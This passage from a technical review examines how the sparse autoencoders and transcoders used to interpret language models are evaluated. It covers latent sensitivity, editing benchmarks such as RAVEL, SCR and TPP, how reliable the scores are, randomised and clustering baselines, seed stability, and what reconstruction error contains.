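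Tian and colleagues tested latents from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million latents, and 1,347 of those tested had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. Each latent was tested on only ten passages, so some of the 82 could have scored low by chance. A latent with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23, so roughly 2% of the latents that looked very interpretable were nearly useless for detecting the concept they seemed to represent.

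The problem may be worse for the latents that auditors care about most. Tian and colleagues excluded latents with fewer than 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, and latents that often failed on shortened passages. Together these rules removed 79% of the latents in their widest SAEs. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries got wider in all seven SAE designs they compared. Widening the dictionary usually lowers reconstruction error, so a developer who widened it to meet a fidelity threshold could make a latent's failure to activate weaker evidence that the concept is absent.

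### Removing or changing a latent

None of these tests shows what happens to the model when someone edits a latent. SAEBench includes four that involve editing. One sets latents to negative values to make the model forget dangerous biology without losing other knowledge. The other three work as follows:

- RAVEL copies latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". A good SAE makes the model place Paris in Japan while still expecting its residents to speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen attribute and success at leaving others alone.
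- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that learned to identify professions from biographies in which profession and gender always went together. The evaluator sets the latents most related to gender to zero and measures how much better the classifier then does on balanced data.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each profession. The evaluator removes the latents that matter most to one classifier, and the score is high if that classifier gets worse and the others don't.

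SCR and TPP measure how an edit affects classifiers that read the SAE's output. This is quicker than running the rest of the model, but a good score doesn't prove that the edit would change what the model writes.

Gao and colleagues removed latents one at a time from an SAE on GPT-2 small and measured how widely the effects spread over the possible output tokens. Removing a latent affected the equivalent of 10% to 14% of the tokens, compared with 60% for a single coordinate of the residual stream. Raising L0 made the effects more concentrated, up to a point, but it also made the latents harder to describe with simple token patterns, so the two tests rank SAEs differently.

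The latents that best predict a behaviour can also be the wrong ones to edit. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example in which Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 34.9% to "Turkish" after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked latents by how strongly their activity was related to the model's answers on prompts of this kind. Removing the top latent barely changed the probability, while removing the 23rd raised it to 40.3%.

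For example, suppose two coordinates of the activation are always equal on natural text, and the later layers use only the second. A classifier could predict the output perfectly from the first coordinate, but editing that coordinate would not change the output. We couldn't discover this from any amount of natural text, because the two coordinates never differ there. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an edit moves the activation in a direction in which activations on natural prompts don't vary, data from those prompts can't determine the size or even the sign of the edit's effect.

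They recommend calculating the model's gradient, which gives the effect of a very small edit. In four models, gradients predicted the correct sign for 91% to 97% of the single-latent removals that had any effect, compared with 17% to 35% for classifiers. The classifiers scored so low partly because they read only the last token and because a prediction of no effect counted as wrong. For most latents, gradients became unreliable when the edit was several times larger than the latent's normal maximum. An auditor who wants to make a causal claim should therefore use gradients to choose latents and then run the edit.

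### Measuring error and interpretability together

Within one SAE design, latents often become harder to interpret as reconstruction error falls. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) shows that changing the design can weaken or reverse this relation. A transcoder has the same sparse structure as an SAE, but it learns to predict a layer block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing the output from itself. A skip transcoder adds a direct linear path from input to output. The table gives results for the small model Pythia-160M with 32 or 64 active latents.

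| Tool | Fuzzing score (32) | Rise in loss (32) | Fuzzing score (64) | Rise in loss (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 74.6% | 1.10% | 71.8% | 0.79% |
| Transcoder | 85.4% | 1.23% | 83.7% | 1.46% |
| Skip transcoder | 86.4% | 0.73% | 86.9% | 0.59% |

Doubling the SAE's active latents lowered both its error and its interpretability. The plain transcoder was much more interpretable than the SAE but damaged the model's predictions more. With 32 active latents, the SAE would pass a limit of 1.2% on the rise in loss, and the more interpretable transcoder would fail it. The skip transcoder was more interpretable than the SAE and damaged predictions less, and Paulo and colleagues got the same result on three larger models. On Gemma 2 2B, for example, the skip transcoder had a fuzzing score of 84.6% and raised the loss by 0.53%, compared with 80.5% and 1.60% for the SAE.

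The skip transcoder's advantage in fidelity is less impressive than it looks, because some of the improvement in loss probably comes from its linear path. This path is an ordinary dense matrix, which Paulo and colleagues left for future work to interpret, so an auditor who read only the latents would miss part of what the transcoder computes. Transcoders also had about as much absorption as SAEs.

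Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They tested whether more interpretable SAEs are more useful for steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activation to change what the model writes. They trained 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six sparsity levels, and compared each SAE's automated interpretability score with its steering score. For the steering score, a language model judged whether the steered text contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

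The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was highest, at 0.54, for an L0 of about 50, and fell to 0.18 at L0s of 160 and 320. It was −0.22 at an L0 of 520 and −0.20 for Gated SAEs, but both negative values could easily be chance. Interpretability is therefore somewhat useful to an auditor for predicting how well very sparse SAEs steer, but of little use for dense ones.

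Wang and colleagues then kept only the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its likeliest next tokens. This more than doubled the average steering score in all three models. The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and the percentage improvement in its steering score was −0.07, which is consistent with no relation. They conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the best steering latents. This conclusion may be right, but percentage improvement also depends on the starting score, and SAEs that steered badly at first had more room to improve. Correlating interpretability with the final steering score would test this more directly.

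### How reliable the scores are

These comparisons depend on reliable scores. In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of six SAEBench evaluations. Chanin first ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. If s is the standard deviation across the five runs, the scores of two SAEs scored once each must differ by about 3.9s for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. The table gives some of the results.

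| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 tasks, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, changing the chosen attribute | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

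The smallest reliable difference for TPP is nearly as large as the score itself, so a single run is almost worthless for comparing SAEs.

Chanin also scored four very different SAEs at 28 points during training. Squared error separated them far more clearly and steadily than any other score. With 500 latents removed, SCR and TPP both got worse during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. At its standard setting of 10 latents, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs.

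Developers more often compare similar SAEs, and the scores were worse at telling these apart. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each. The variants differed by more than chance would explain on only seven of 34 scores, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, including SCR with 10 latents removed, the best variant was different for each seed.

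A third check used synthetic activations built from known features, so Chanin could compare each score with the truth. SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP scores at the standard setting didn't correlate with how well an SAE had recovered the features. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both. Sparse probing scores did track the truth, but they levelled off too early. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average match between their latents' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin couldn't test automated interpretability or RAVEL this way, because synthetic features have no meaning in words.

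Even a very repeatable score can miss a serious fault. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a working SAE, so that each latent kept its encoder but got another latent's decoder direction. A latent that activates on French might then add the direction for legal language to the reconstruction. The automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790, and the sparse probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857. Both scores depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder alone determines. The score on RAVEL, which uses the decoder, fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

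An auditor could still use the shuffled SAE to detect French, but switching off its "French" latent would change something else. The fault would show up in the squared error, so it is worth reporting alongside the interpretability scores. But squared error can't replace those scores, because in the toy model described earlier, the dictionary with every latent wrong had a lower squared error than the correct one.

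## Checking scores against random baselines

A score is evidence of a structure only if it drops when someone destroys that structure. Automated interpretability scores did not drop when Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions. Evaluators can test any score this way.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis then reported brain regions that predicted the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Interpretability researchers can run a similar check by applying their methods to a network with randomised weights. In the paper's example, a simple classifier applied to a randomised language model still predicted the sentiment of film reviews better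 than chance.

With an SAE, there are two networks to randomise: the SAE and the model whose activations it reads. They give quite different results.

### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with synthetic activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. Their SAEs had the correct width and L0. For each feature, they looked for the latent with the most similar direction.

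When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. In a more realistic version of the test, the most common features appeared on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

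This is a hard test, with one active feature for every five dimensions, compared with one active latent for every 14 in an SAE with an L0 of 160 on Gemma 2 2B. The rarest features also contribute almost nothing to the variance, so training on squared error does little to make an SAE learn them. But TopK succeeded when features were equally common, so recovery was possible in that setting, and the other designs failed to achieve it while reconstructing fairly well. On SynthSAEBench, where features are correlated, a TopK SAE and a BatchTopK SAE both explained about 90% of the variance, yet the average similarity between true features and their nearest latents was 0.64 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK.

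### Freezing parts of the SAE

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that could not learn properly:

- In the frozen decoder design, every latent has a random direction that never changes. The encoder still learns when to activate each latent.
- In the frozen encoder design, each latent responds to a random direction in the activation. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
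- In the soft-frozen decoder design, the latents' directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. RAVEL is the test that edits facts about cities. Guessing would give 0.5 on the probing tasks.

| Design | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
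|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability and the fully trained one scored 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

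These gaps are uncomfortably small, but the paper's headline comparison takes the best frozen design for each score, and no single design matches the trained SAE on all of them. The frozen designs are also less random than they sound. Probing depends only on when latents are active, and the frozen decoder design learns that normally. A soft-frozen latent can also move partway from its random starting direction. For example, its direction could be 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times the direction for French, which would give it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with French. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that there is practically no chance that a soft-frozen latent will be able to align fully with a given feature, but a latent can be useful without full alignment.

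The results with a tighter limit are harder to explain away. Each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting point, so it could reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with a new feature. Explained variance fell to 69.1%, but the RAVEL score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681.

The frozen encoder is the strictest baseline for probing, and its score of 0.638 shows how well a large dictionary can score by chance. Among 73,728 random directions, a few will correlate with almost any concept, so an auditor who searches a dictionary for "the French latent" will find a candidate whether or not the SAE has learned one.

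Of the four kinds of score, explained variance distinguished trained from frozen SAEs most reliably. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, in 21 on probing and in 20 on RAVEL. With three seeds per design, a non-significant gap doesn't show that two designs are equally good. RAVEL also had little room to show a gap at two of the three layers. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE had an explained variance of zero and probing at chance, but still scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Half of the RAVEL score is for leaving other attributes unchanged, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5.

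Reconstruction can therefore show that an SAE has learned more than a random dictionary, but the synthetic test shows that what it learned may still be wrong. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

### Randomising the model

A frozen SAE still reads the activations of a trained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the model instead. They trained ordinary TopK SAEs on the residual streams of the Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared the trained model with four variants:

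- a model with random weights that kept the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output) left in place
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector for every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

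On fuzzing, one of the automated interpretability tests, the first three variants scored much closer to the trained model than to the control, which was near chance. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider for small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that interpretability scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. The randomised models were also mostly closer to the trained model than to the control on explained variance and cosine similarity. Loss recovered was not useful for this comparison because a random model predicts text very poorly with or without an SAE.

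Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated the models. If a latent has a share p(v) of its total activity on token v, the entropy of its activity is:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

A latent that responds only to "stop" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1. In trained models, average entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomised models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. However, the control also had high entropy, so high entropy isn't proof of abstraction.

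### What random networks keep

The main reply to this study is that a random network is not an empty one. It gives the word "stop" a similar vector wherever the word appears, so an SAE can find a latent for "stop", and single-word latents are the easiest kind to describe and score. Heap and colleagues make the same point with algebra. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few sparse features, x = Fz + noise, where the columns of F are the features' directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives:

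Wx = (WF)z + W·noise

The same sparse features remain, but their directions change. In toy experiments, passing data through a small random network seemed to make the data easier to describe sparsely. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains the transformer results.

This reply seems right, and it limits what the random-transformer study shows. The latents from a random model are readable, and an auditor could use one to detect that a text contains the word "stop". But it would be a mistake to infer from the score that the model learned something about the word. Readable latents may also be unusually easy to get from a random model when the data is language, because words are already sparse and meaningful. Heap and colleagues note that earlier researchers working on chess found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

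A second reply is that tests on a downstream task do distinguish trained models from random ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two image models, BiomedParse and DINOv3, and on a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. They then used the SAEs' latents to classify anatomy in CT and MRI scans. The last column gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

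| Model | Explained variance | Anatomy classification (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 89.0% to 94.1% | about 0.82 at best |
| DINOv3 | 64.9% to 84.1% | about 0.85 at best |
| BiomedParse with random weights | 58.7% to 91.5% | 0.61 to 0.65 |

A fidelity threshold of 90% would accept some of the SAEs trained on the random model and reject every one trained on DINOv3, even though the DINOv3 SAEs had the most useful latents. The classification test correctly ranks the DINOv3 SAEs above those trained on the random model.

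This result is compatible with the frozen SAEs' good results on probing and RAVEL because the two studies randomized different things. A frozen SAE still receives the trained model's activations, and a large enough random dictionary will pick up some of the information in them. The random BiomedParse never learned anatomy, so an SAE had much less to find. Downstream tests are therefore good evidence that the information is in the model, but weaker evidence that the SAE has separated it into the right latents.

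Beating a baseline may not be enough either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) labelled each latent in four SAEs with the next token that was most over-represented when the latent was active, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common as usual. This test rejected all 16 artificial latents, which included random directions and nearly dead latents. The study then removed the 150 strongest latents from each SAE, one at a time, to see whether predictions of the labelled token suffered more than other predictions. They did for 45% of the latents it could evaluate, compared with 0.5% of similarly active control latents. The labels carry information, but an auditor who treated every accepted label as a causal claim would have had support for fewer than half of them, although removal can miss weak effects.

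### One cluster or one direction

Some useful baselines involve no random weights. Heimersheim tested how well k-means clustering reconstructs activations. This method chooses a fixed number of centre points and replaces each activation with the nearest centre point, which makes it roughly equivalent to an SAE with one active latent. In Heimersheim's corrected figures for Pythia-70M, with 4,096 or 16,384 clusters, it explained 86% to 87% of the variance at layer 3 and 72% to 75% at layer 4.

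The comparison with clustering matters because an SAE is supposed to show that an activation is a sum of several features, such as French text plus legal language. Clustering can't represent a sum, so it would need one centre for French legal texts, another for French poetry, and so on. If clustering still explains 80% of the variance, then an SAE that explains 80% is not evidence that activations are sums. Better SAEs explained more than 90%, with many more active latents. Heimersheim considers the result evidence neither for nor against SAEs, and adds that the SAEs in the comparison may have been weak.

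Clustering may do well partly because activations vary so much along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance at the middle layers of ten models. The cause is a small number of extremely large values, often on the first token of a text. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but the first principal component alone accounts for about 99.89%, and the SAEs left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. The SAEs still did better on that remainder than a standard method that rebuilds each activation from 64 principal components, so they had learned something that can't be seen from the 99.96% figure.

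### Training the same SAE twice

Even if an SAE beats all these baselines, many of its latents may depend on its random initialization. Researchers test this by retraining the SAE with a different seed and checking whether the same latents reappear. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) did this with 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing if another SAE had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable share fell with more training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

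Better reconstruction often came with less stability. Raising the number of active latents from 32 to 80 increased explained variance from 86% to 90%, but it also increased the share of unstable latents from 5% to 12%. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents but explained only 83% to 86% of the variance. JumpReLU was a partial exception, with 90% explained variance and 4% unstable latents at an L0 of 93.

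As a group, unstable latents occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they aren't simply noise. Each SAE divided that region differently, just as two different pairs of directions can describe the same plane. Removing unstable latents did less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Stability passed the random-model check that automated interpretability had failed. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed, although the latents could still get high interpretability scores.

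Low reconstruction error is weak evidence that training again would produce a similar dictionary. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. It ended at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. Random dictionaries score about 0.3 because some of their thousands of directions happen to lie close together, so a score of 0.3 here would be no evidence that the seeds agree. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in runs with limited compute, similarity was within 1.5% of the random value when reconstruction already appeared to have converged. A developer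 who stops training as soon as the error levels off could therefore deliver a dictionary that is no more repeatable than a random one.

Similarity scores can also be misleading. When Liu restarted dead latents during training, agreement between seeds jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below that of SAEs trained without restarts.

The latents that look most important can be the least repeatable, which is the worst case for an auditor. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the loss rose when they removed each one. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. They attribute this to the dominant direction. An SAE can rebuild that direction from many different sets of partly aligned latents whose other components cancel out. Removing one latent disrupts the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so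 the latent looks important. This doesn't contradict Gerasimov's finding, because the latents responsible make up only about 1% of the dictionary.

Delisle and Tan largely fixed the problem by adding a penalty on the latents' strengths. The share of the top 50 latents that matched another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%. No fidelity threshold could therefore have distinguished the SAEs trained with the penalty from those trained without it.

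### Reporting the margin

An evaluator can make a score easier to interpret by reporting how far it exceeds its baseline. With s for the SAE's score, b for the baseline's and m for the best possible score:

margin = s − b

relative margin = (s − b) / (m − b)

The Qwen SAEs explained 99.963% of the variance (s), and the first principal component alone explained 99.888% (b). The maximum (m) is 100%, so the SAEs explained 0.075 of the remaining 0.112 points, a relative margin of 67%. The BatchTopK SAE on Gemma exceeded the soft-frozen baseline by 6.7 points of explained variance, a relative margin of 31%.

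The right baseline depends on what the auditor wants to claim:

| Claim | Baseline |
|---|---|
| The SAE learned useful latents | The same SAE with a frozen encoder or decoder |
| The latents reflect what the model learned | An SAE trained on the same model with random weights |
| Activations are sums of features | Clustering with as many clusters as the SAE has latents |
| The SAE captures more than one dominant direction | The first principal component |
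| The latents would reappear in another run | Similarity between random dictionaries of the same size |

A random rotation of the activations is a poor baseline for an audit. If an evaluator feeds the rotated activations to the existing SAE, reconstruction will get much worse for almost any trained SAE, good or bad, so the baseline is too easy to beat. If the evaluator instead retrains the SAE on the rotated activations, the SAE can reconstruct them exactly as well as it did the originals, because its directions can rotate too.

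The margin also needs an uncertainty estimate. On probing with one latent, the trained SAE on Gemma scored 0.721 and the frozen decoder 0.692, a margin of 0.029. The 95% interval, based on the spread over three seeds, runs from about −0.02 to 0.08, so the trained SAE could be clearly better or slightly worse. The margin is also below 0.035, the smallest difference that Chanin's repeated evaluations suggest is reliable for this kind of probing. For explained variance, the margin is 6.7 points, with an interval of only about ±0.2 points.

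Another option is to train many randomised baselines and count how many the SAE beats. If it beats all B of them, the smallest p-value the evaluator can report is 1/(B + 1), which is 25% for three baselines and just under 5% for 20. Each of Korznikov's SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so 20 baselines would take about 10 days on the same hardware. This is manageable for a small model, but a frontier model could require far more compute.

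A developer who chooses the baseline after seeing the scores can pick one that is easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, shows how to prevent this. The study wrote its predictions, thresholds and scoring rules into the analysis code, and stored a timestamped fingerprint of that code before training any of the networks for the final test. An auditor could ask a developer to do the same with the baseline, the number of seeds and the smallest margin over the baseline that would count.

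## What the unreconstructed part contains

A reconstruction score measures the size of the unreconstructed part. Whether that part matters to an audit depends on what it contains, which could be noise that doesn't affect the model's output or concepts that later layers use.

### Comparing the error with random noise

In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors on GPT-2 small do more damage than random errors of the same size. For each activation x with reconstruction x̂, Gurnee picked a random point at the same distance from x:

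ε = ‖x − x̂‖

x_random = x + εu, where u is a random direction of length 1

If the SAE's error is just noise, replacing x with the SAE's reconstruction or with the random point should change the model's predictions by about the same amount. Gurnee ran this comparison on 2 million tokens. On the residual stream, the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large with the reconstruction as with the random point, depending on the layer. On attention outputs, it was 0.9 to 1.7 times as large.

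Shrinkage did not explain the gap. The build-up of errors over a text did not explain it either, because the SAE's reconstruction still did more than twice as much damage as a random point when Gurnee replaced the activation on only one token. The gap varied a lot between tokens. Many reconstructions were no worse than a typical random point, while many others were far worse. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have one at other layers too. Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, and that reducing the error further might not make them more faithful.

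The main objection is that a random direction is too easy a comparison. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions. If later layers used only 50 perpendicular directions in it, a random error would have on average 50/768, or 6.5%, of its squared length in those directions. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so an SAE error with 26% of its squared length there would raise KL divergence about four times as much as a random error of the same size. An error made of pieces of real features could easily reach that share.

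Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) had proposed that small changes around a real activation should barely affect a model, but that changes in the directions of its features should affect it more. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) reran Gurnee's test with two harder comparisons, random directions with the same covariance as real activations and directions taken from real activations. They confirmed Gurnee's gap for ordinary random directions, but the damage from the new directions was generally closer to the SAE's, and at layer 6 it was nearly the same.

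Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) say in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the effect disappeared in these follow-ups. This slightly overstates the change, because Lee and Heimersheim found that the result still varied considerably between layers. But the errors no longer look unusually harmful.

In the harder comparison, the random change resembles the difference between two real activations, which is a difference in content. If an SAE's error does as much damage as that change, the error probably contains content too. The follow-ups counter the claim that SAE errors are unusually damaging, but they don't give an auditor reason to treat the missing part as harmless noise.

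A related experiment suggests that a list of latents omits something besides the reconstruction error. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), built artificial activations by adding up SAE latents. These behaved more like real activations when the researchers matched some statistical and geometric properties of real latents, but they still lacked the plateau around real activations, where small changes have little effect. The model may therefore depend on relations between latents that nobody has yet identified.

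### Splitting the error into two parts

Engels and colleagues studied the error vector itself. They used linear regression to find the matrix B that best predicts the error e from the activation x, and split the error accordingly (leaving out a constant term):

e = x − x̂

linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = e − Bx

The earlier worked example shows why the split could be informative. The SAE had a latent for "looks like a safety test", with direction u = (0, −0.8, 0.6), but dropped it because two other latents were stronger. If the dictionary had no such latent, the error would always be (u·x)u, the part of x along u. This is linear in x, so B could predict it perfectly. In the original example, the error contains the test component only when two other latents are stronger, and no single matrix can reproduce that condition. We would therefore expect linear error from directions that the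 SAE never learned, and nonlinear error from mistakes in choosing and weighting latents.

The group tested 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activations, and held out 97,000 of them to check the regression's predictions. The linear map B predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector. The predicted error had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with x, so shrinkage alone doesn't explain it. Shrinkage also produces linear error, since a reconstruction of 0.9x leaves an error of 0.1x, but that error would point the same way as x, with a cosine similarity near 1.

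They then looked at what happened as dictionaries grew. For SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with an L0 of about 60, they fitted the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) at width W as:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

The table applies these fits to several widths and divides the linear error into a part that shrinks as the dictionary learns more features and a part that remains. The nonlinear error stayed at about 0.122 regardless of width.

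| Width | Features not yet learned | Remaining linear error | Nonlinear error | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.311 |
| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.251 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.186 |

By this account, about two thirds of the error floor is nonlinear. The new results suggest that much of the floor comes from how the SAE represents activations, and that widening the dictionary won't remove it. Gao and colleagues had speculated that the floor they found for GPT-4 came instead from dense structure in the activations, similar to Gaussian noise.

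The floor also depends on the encoding method, not just the model. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries and the number of active latents the same but chose the latents with gradient pursuit, a slower search procedure, instead of the encoder. The estimated floor fell from 0.186 to 0.136, while the nonlinear part fell only from 0.122 to 0.117. Nonlinear error was also lower in SAEs with more active latents. An audit rule based on "the best achievable error" would therefore have to specify the sparsity and the encoding method along with the model. The estimates are also extrapolations. At the other layers the group examined, nonlinear error did fall somewhat with width, although there were few SAEs to judge by.

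### Whether the nonlinear part is noise

To test whether the linear part of the error holds all the missing concepts and the nonlinear part holds none, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one SAE with 16,384 latents. The new SAEs explained 46% of the variance of the linear part and 41% of the variance of the nonlinear part. On an automated interpretability test, latents from the linear part scored about five percentage points higher than those from the nonlinear part.

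The group interprets this as a sign that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features. That seems right, but the differences are small. A sparse dictionary could still express two fifths of the nonlinear part, and its latents were only slightly harder to describe.

Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error also affect the model's output. Adding either part back to the reconstruction lowered the model's loss roughly in proportion to the part's size, with perhaps a slightly larger improvement for the linear part. An auditor therefore can't dismiss the nonlinear error as irrelevant to the model's output.

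Some of the missing information may be available from other layers. The outputs of SAEs on the preceding layer and on the attention and MLP blocks predicted 6% to 10% of the total error. This could help an auditor tracing a computation through several layers, but it leaves most of the error unexplained.

Larger SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a constant predicted a large SAE's error well. If an auditor finds that a small SAE reconstructs a certain kind of passage badly, training a wider one will probably reduce the error there without changing which passages are worst.

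### Equal error, different information

Two SAEs with the same reconstruction error and the same L0 can still preserve different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves this with a two-dimensional example. The proof concerns linear readouts, which are classifiers or predictors fitted to the activations, as an auditor would do to detect a concept.

Take two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a dictionary of two latents with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both SAEs activate one latent per token, but each makes one of them too strong:

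| Token | Activation | SAE 1 | SAE 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.5) |

Each SAE has an L0 of 1 and a total squared error of 0.5², or 0.25. Now fit a predictor for a label that is 1 on the first token and 0 on the second. Ridge regression, a standard method, chooses weights w that minimise the average squared error of the predictions plus a penalty λ‖w‖². If the first token's activation is (t, 0), its predicted label works out as:

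prediction = t² / (t² + 2λ)

With λ = 0.5, the prediction from the original activation is 0.5. SAE 2 preserves it exactly, while SAE 1 raises it to 0.69. For the opposite label, which is 1 on the second token, SAE 1 preserves the prediction and SAE 2 distorts it. The prediction rises with t for every positive λ, so the same construction works for any penalty. An auditor therefore can't determine which SAE to use for which label from any score based only on error and L0.

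The SAEs in this example distort information without destroying it, because the two tokens are still distinguishable. For an example where information is destroyed, let each activation be (a, b), where a is 1 for French text and 0 otherwise, b is 1 for safety tests and 0 otherwise, and the two are independent and each present half the time. One SAE reconstructs a perfectly and always returns 0.5 for b, while another does the reverse. Both explain 50% of the variance with an L0 of 0.5, but the first SAE's output contains no information about whether the input is a safety test.

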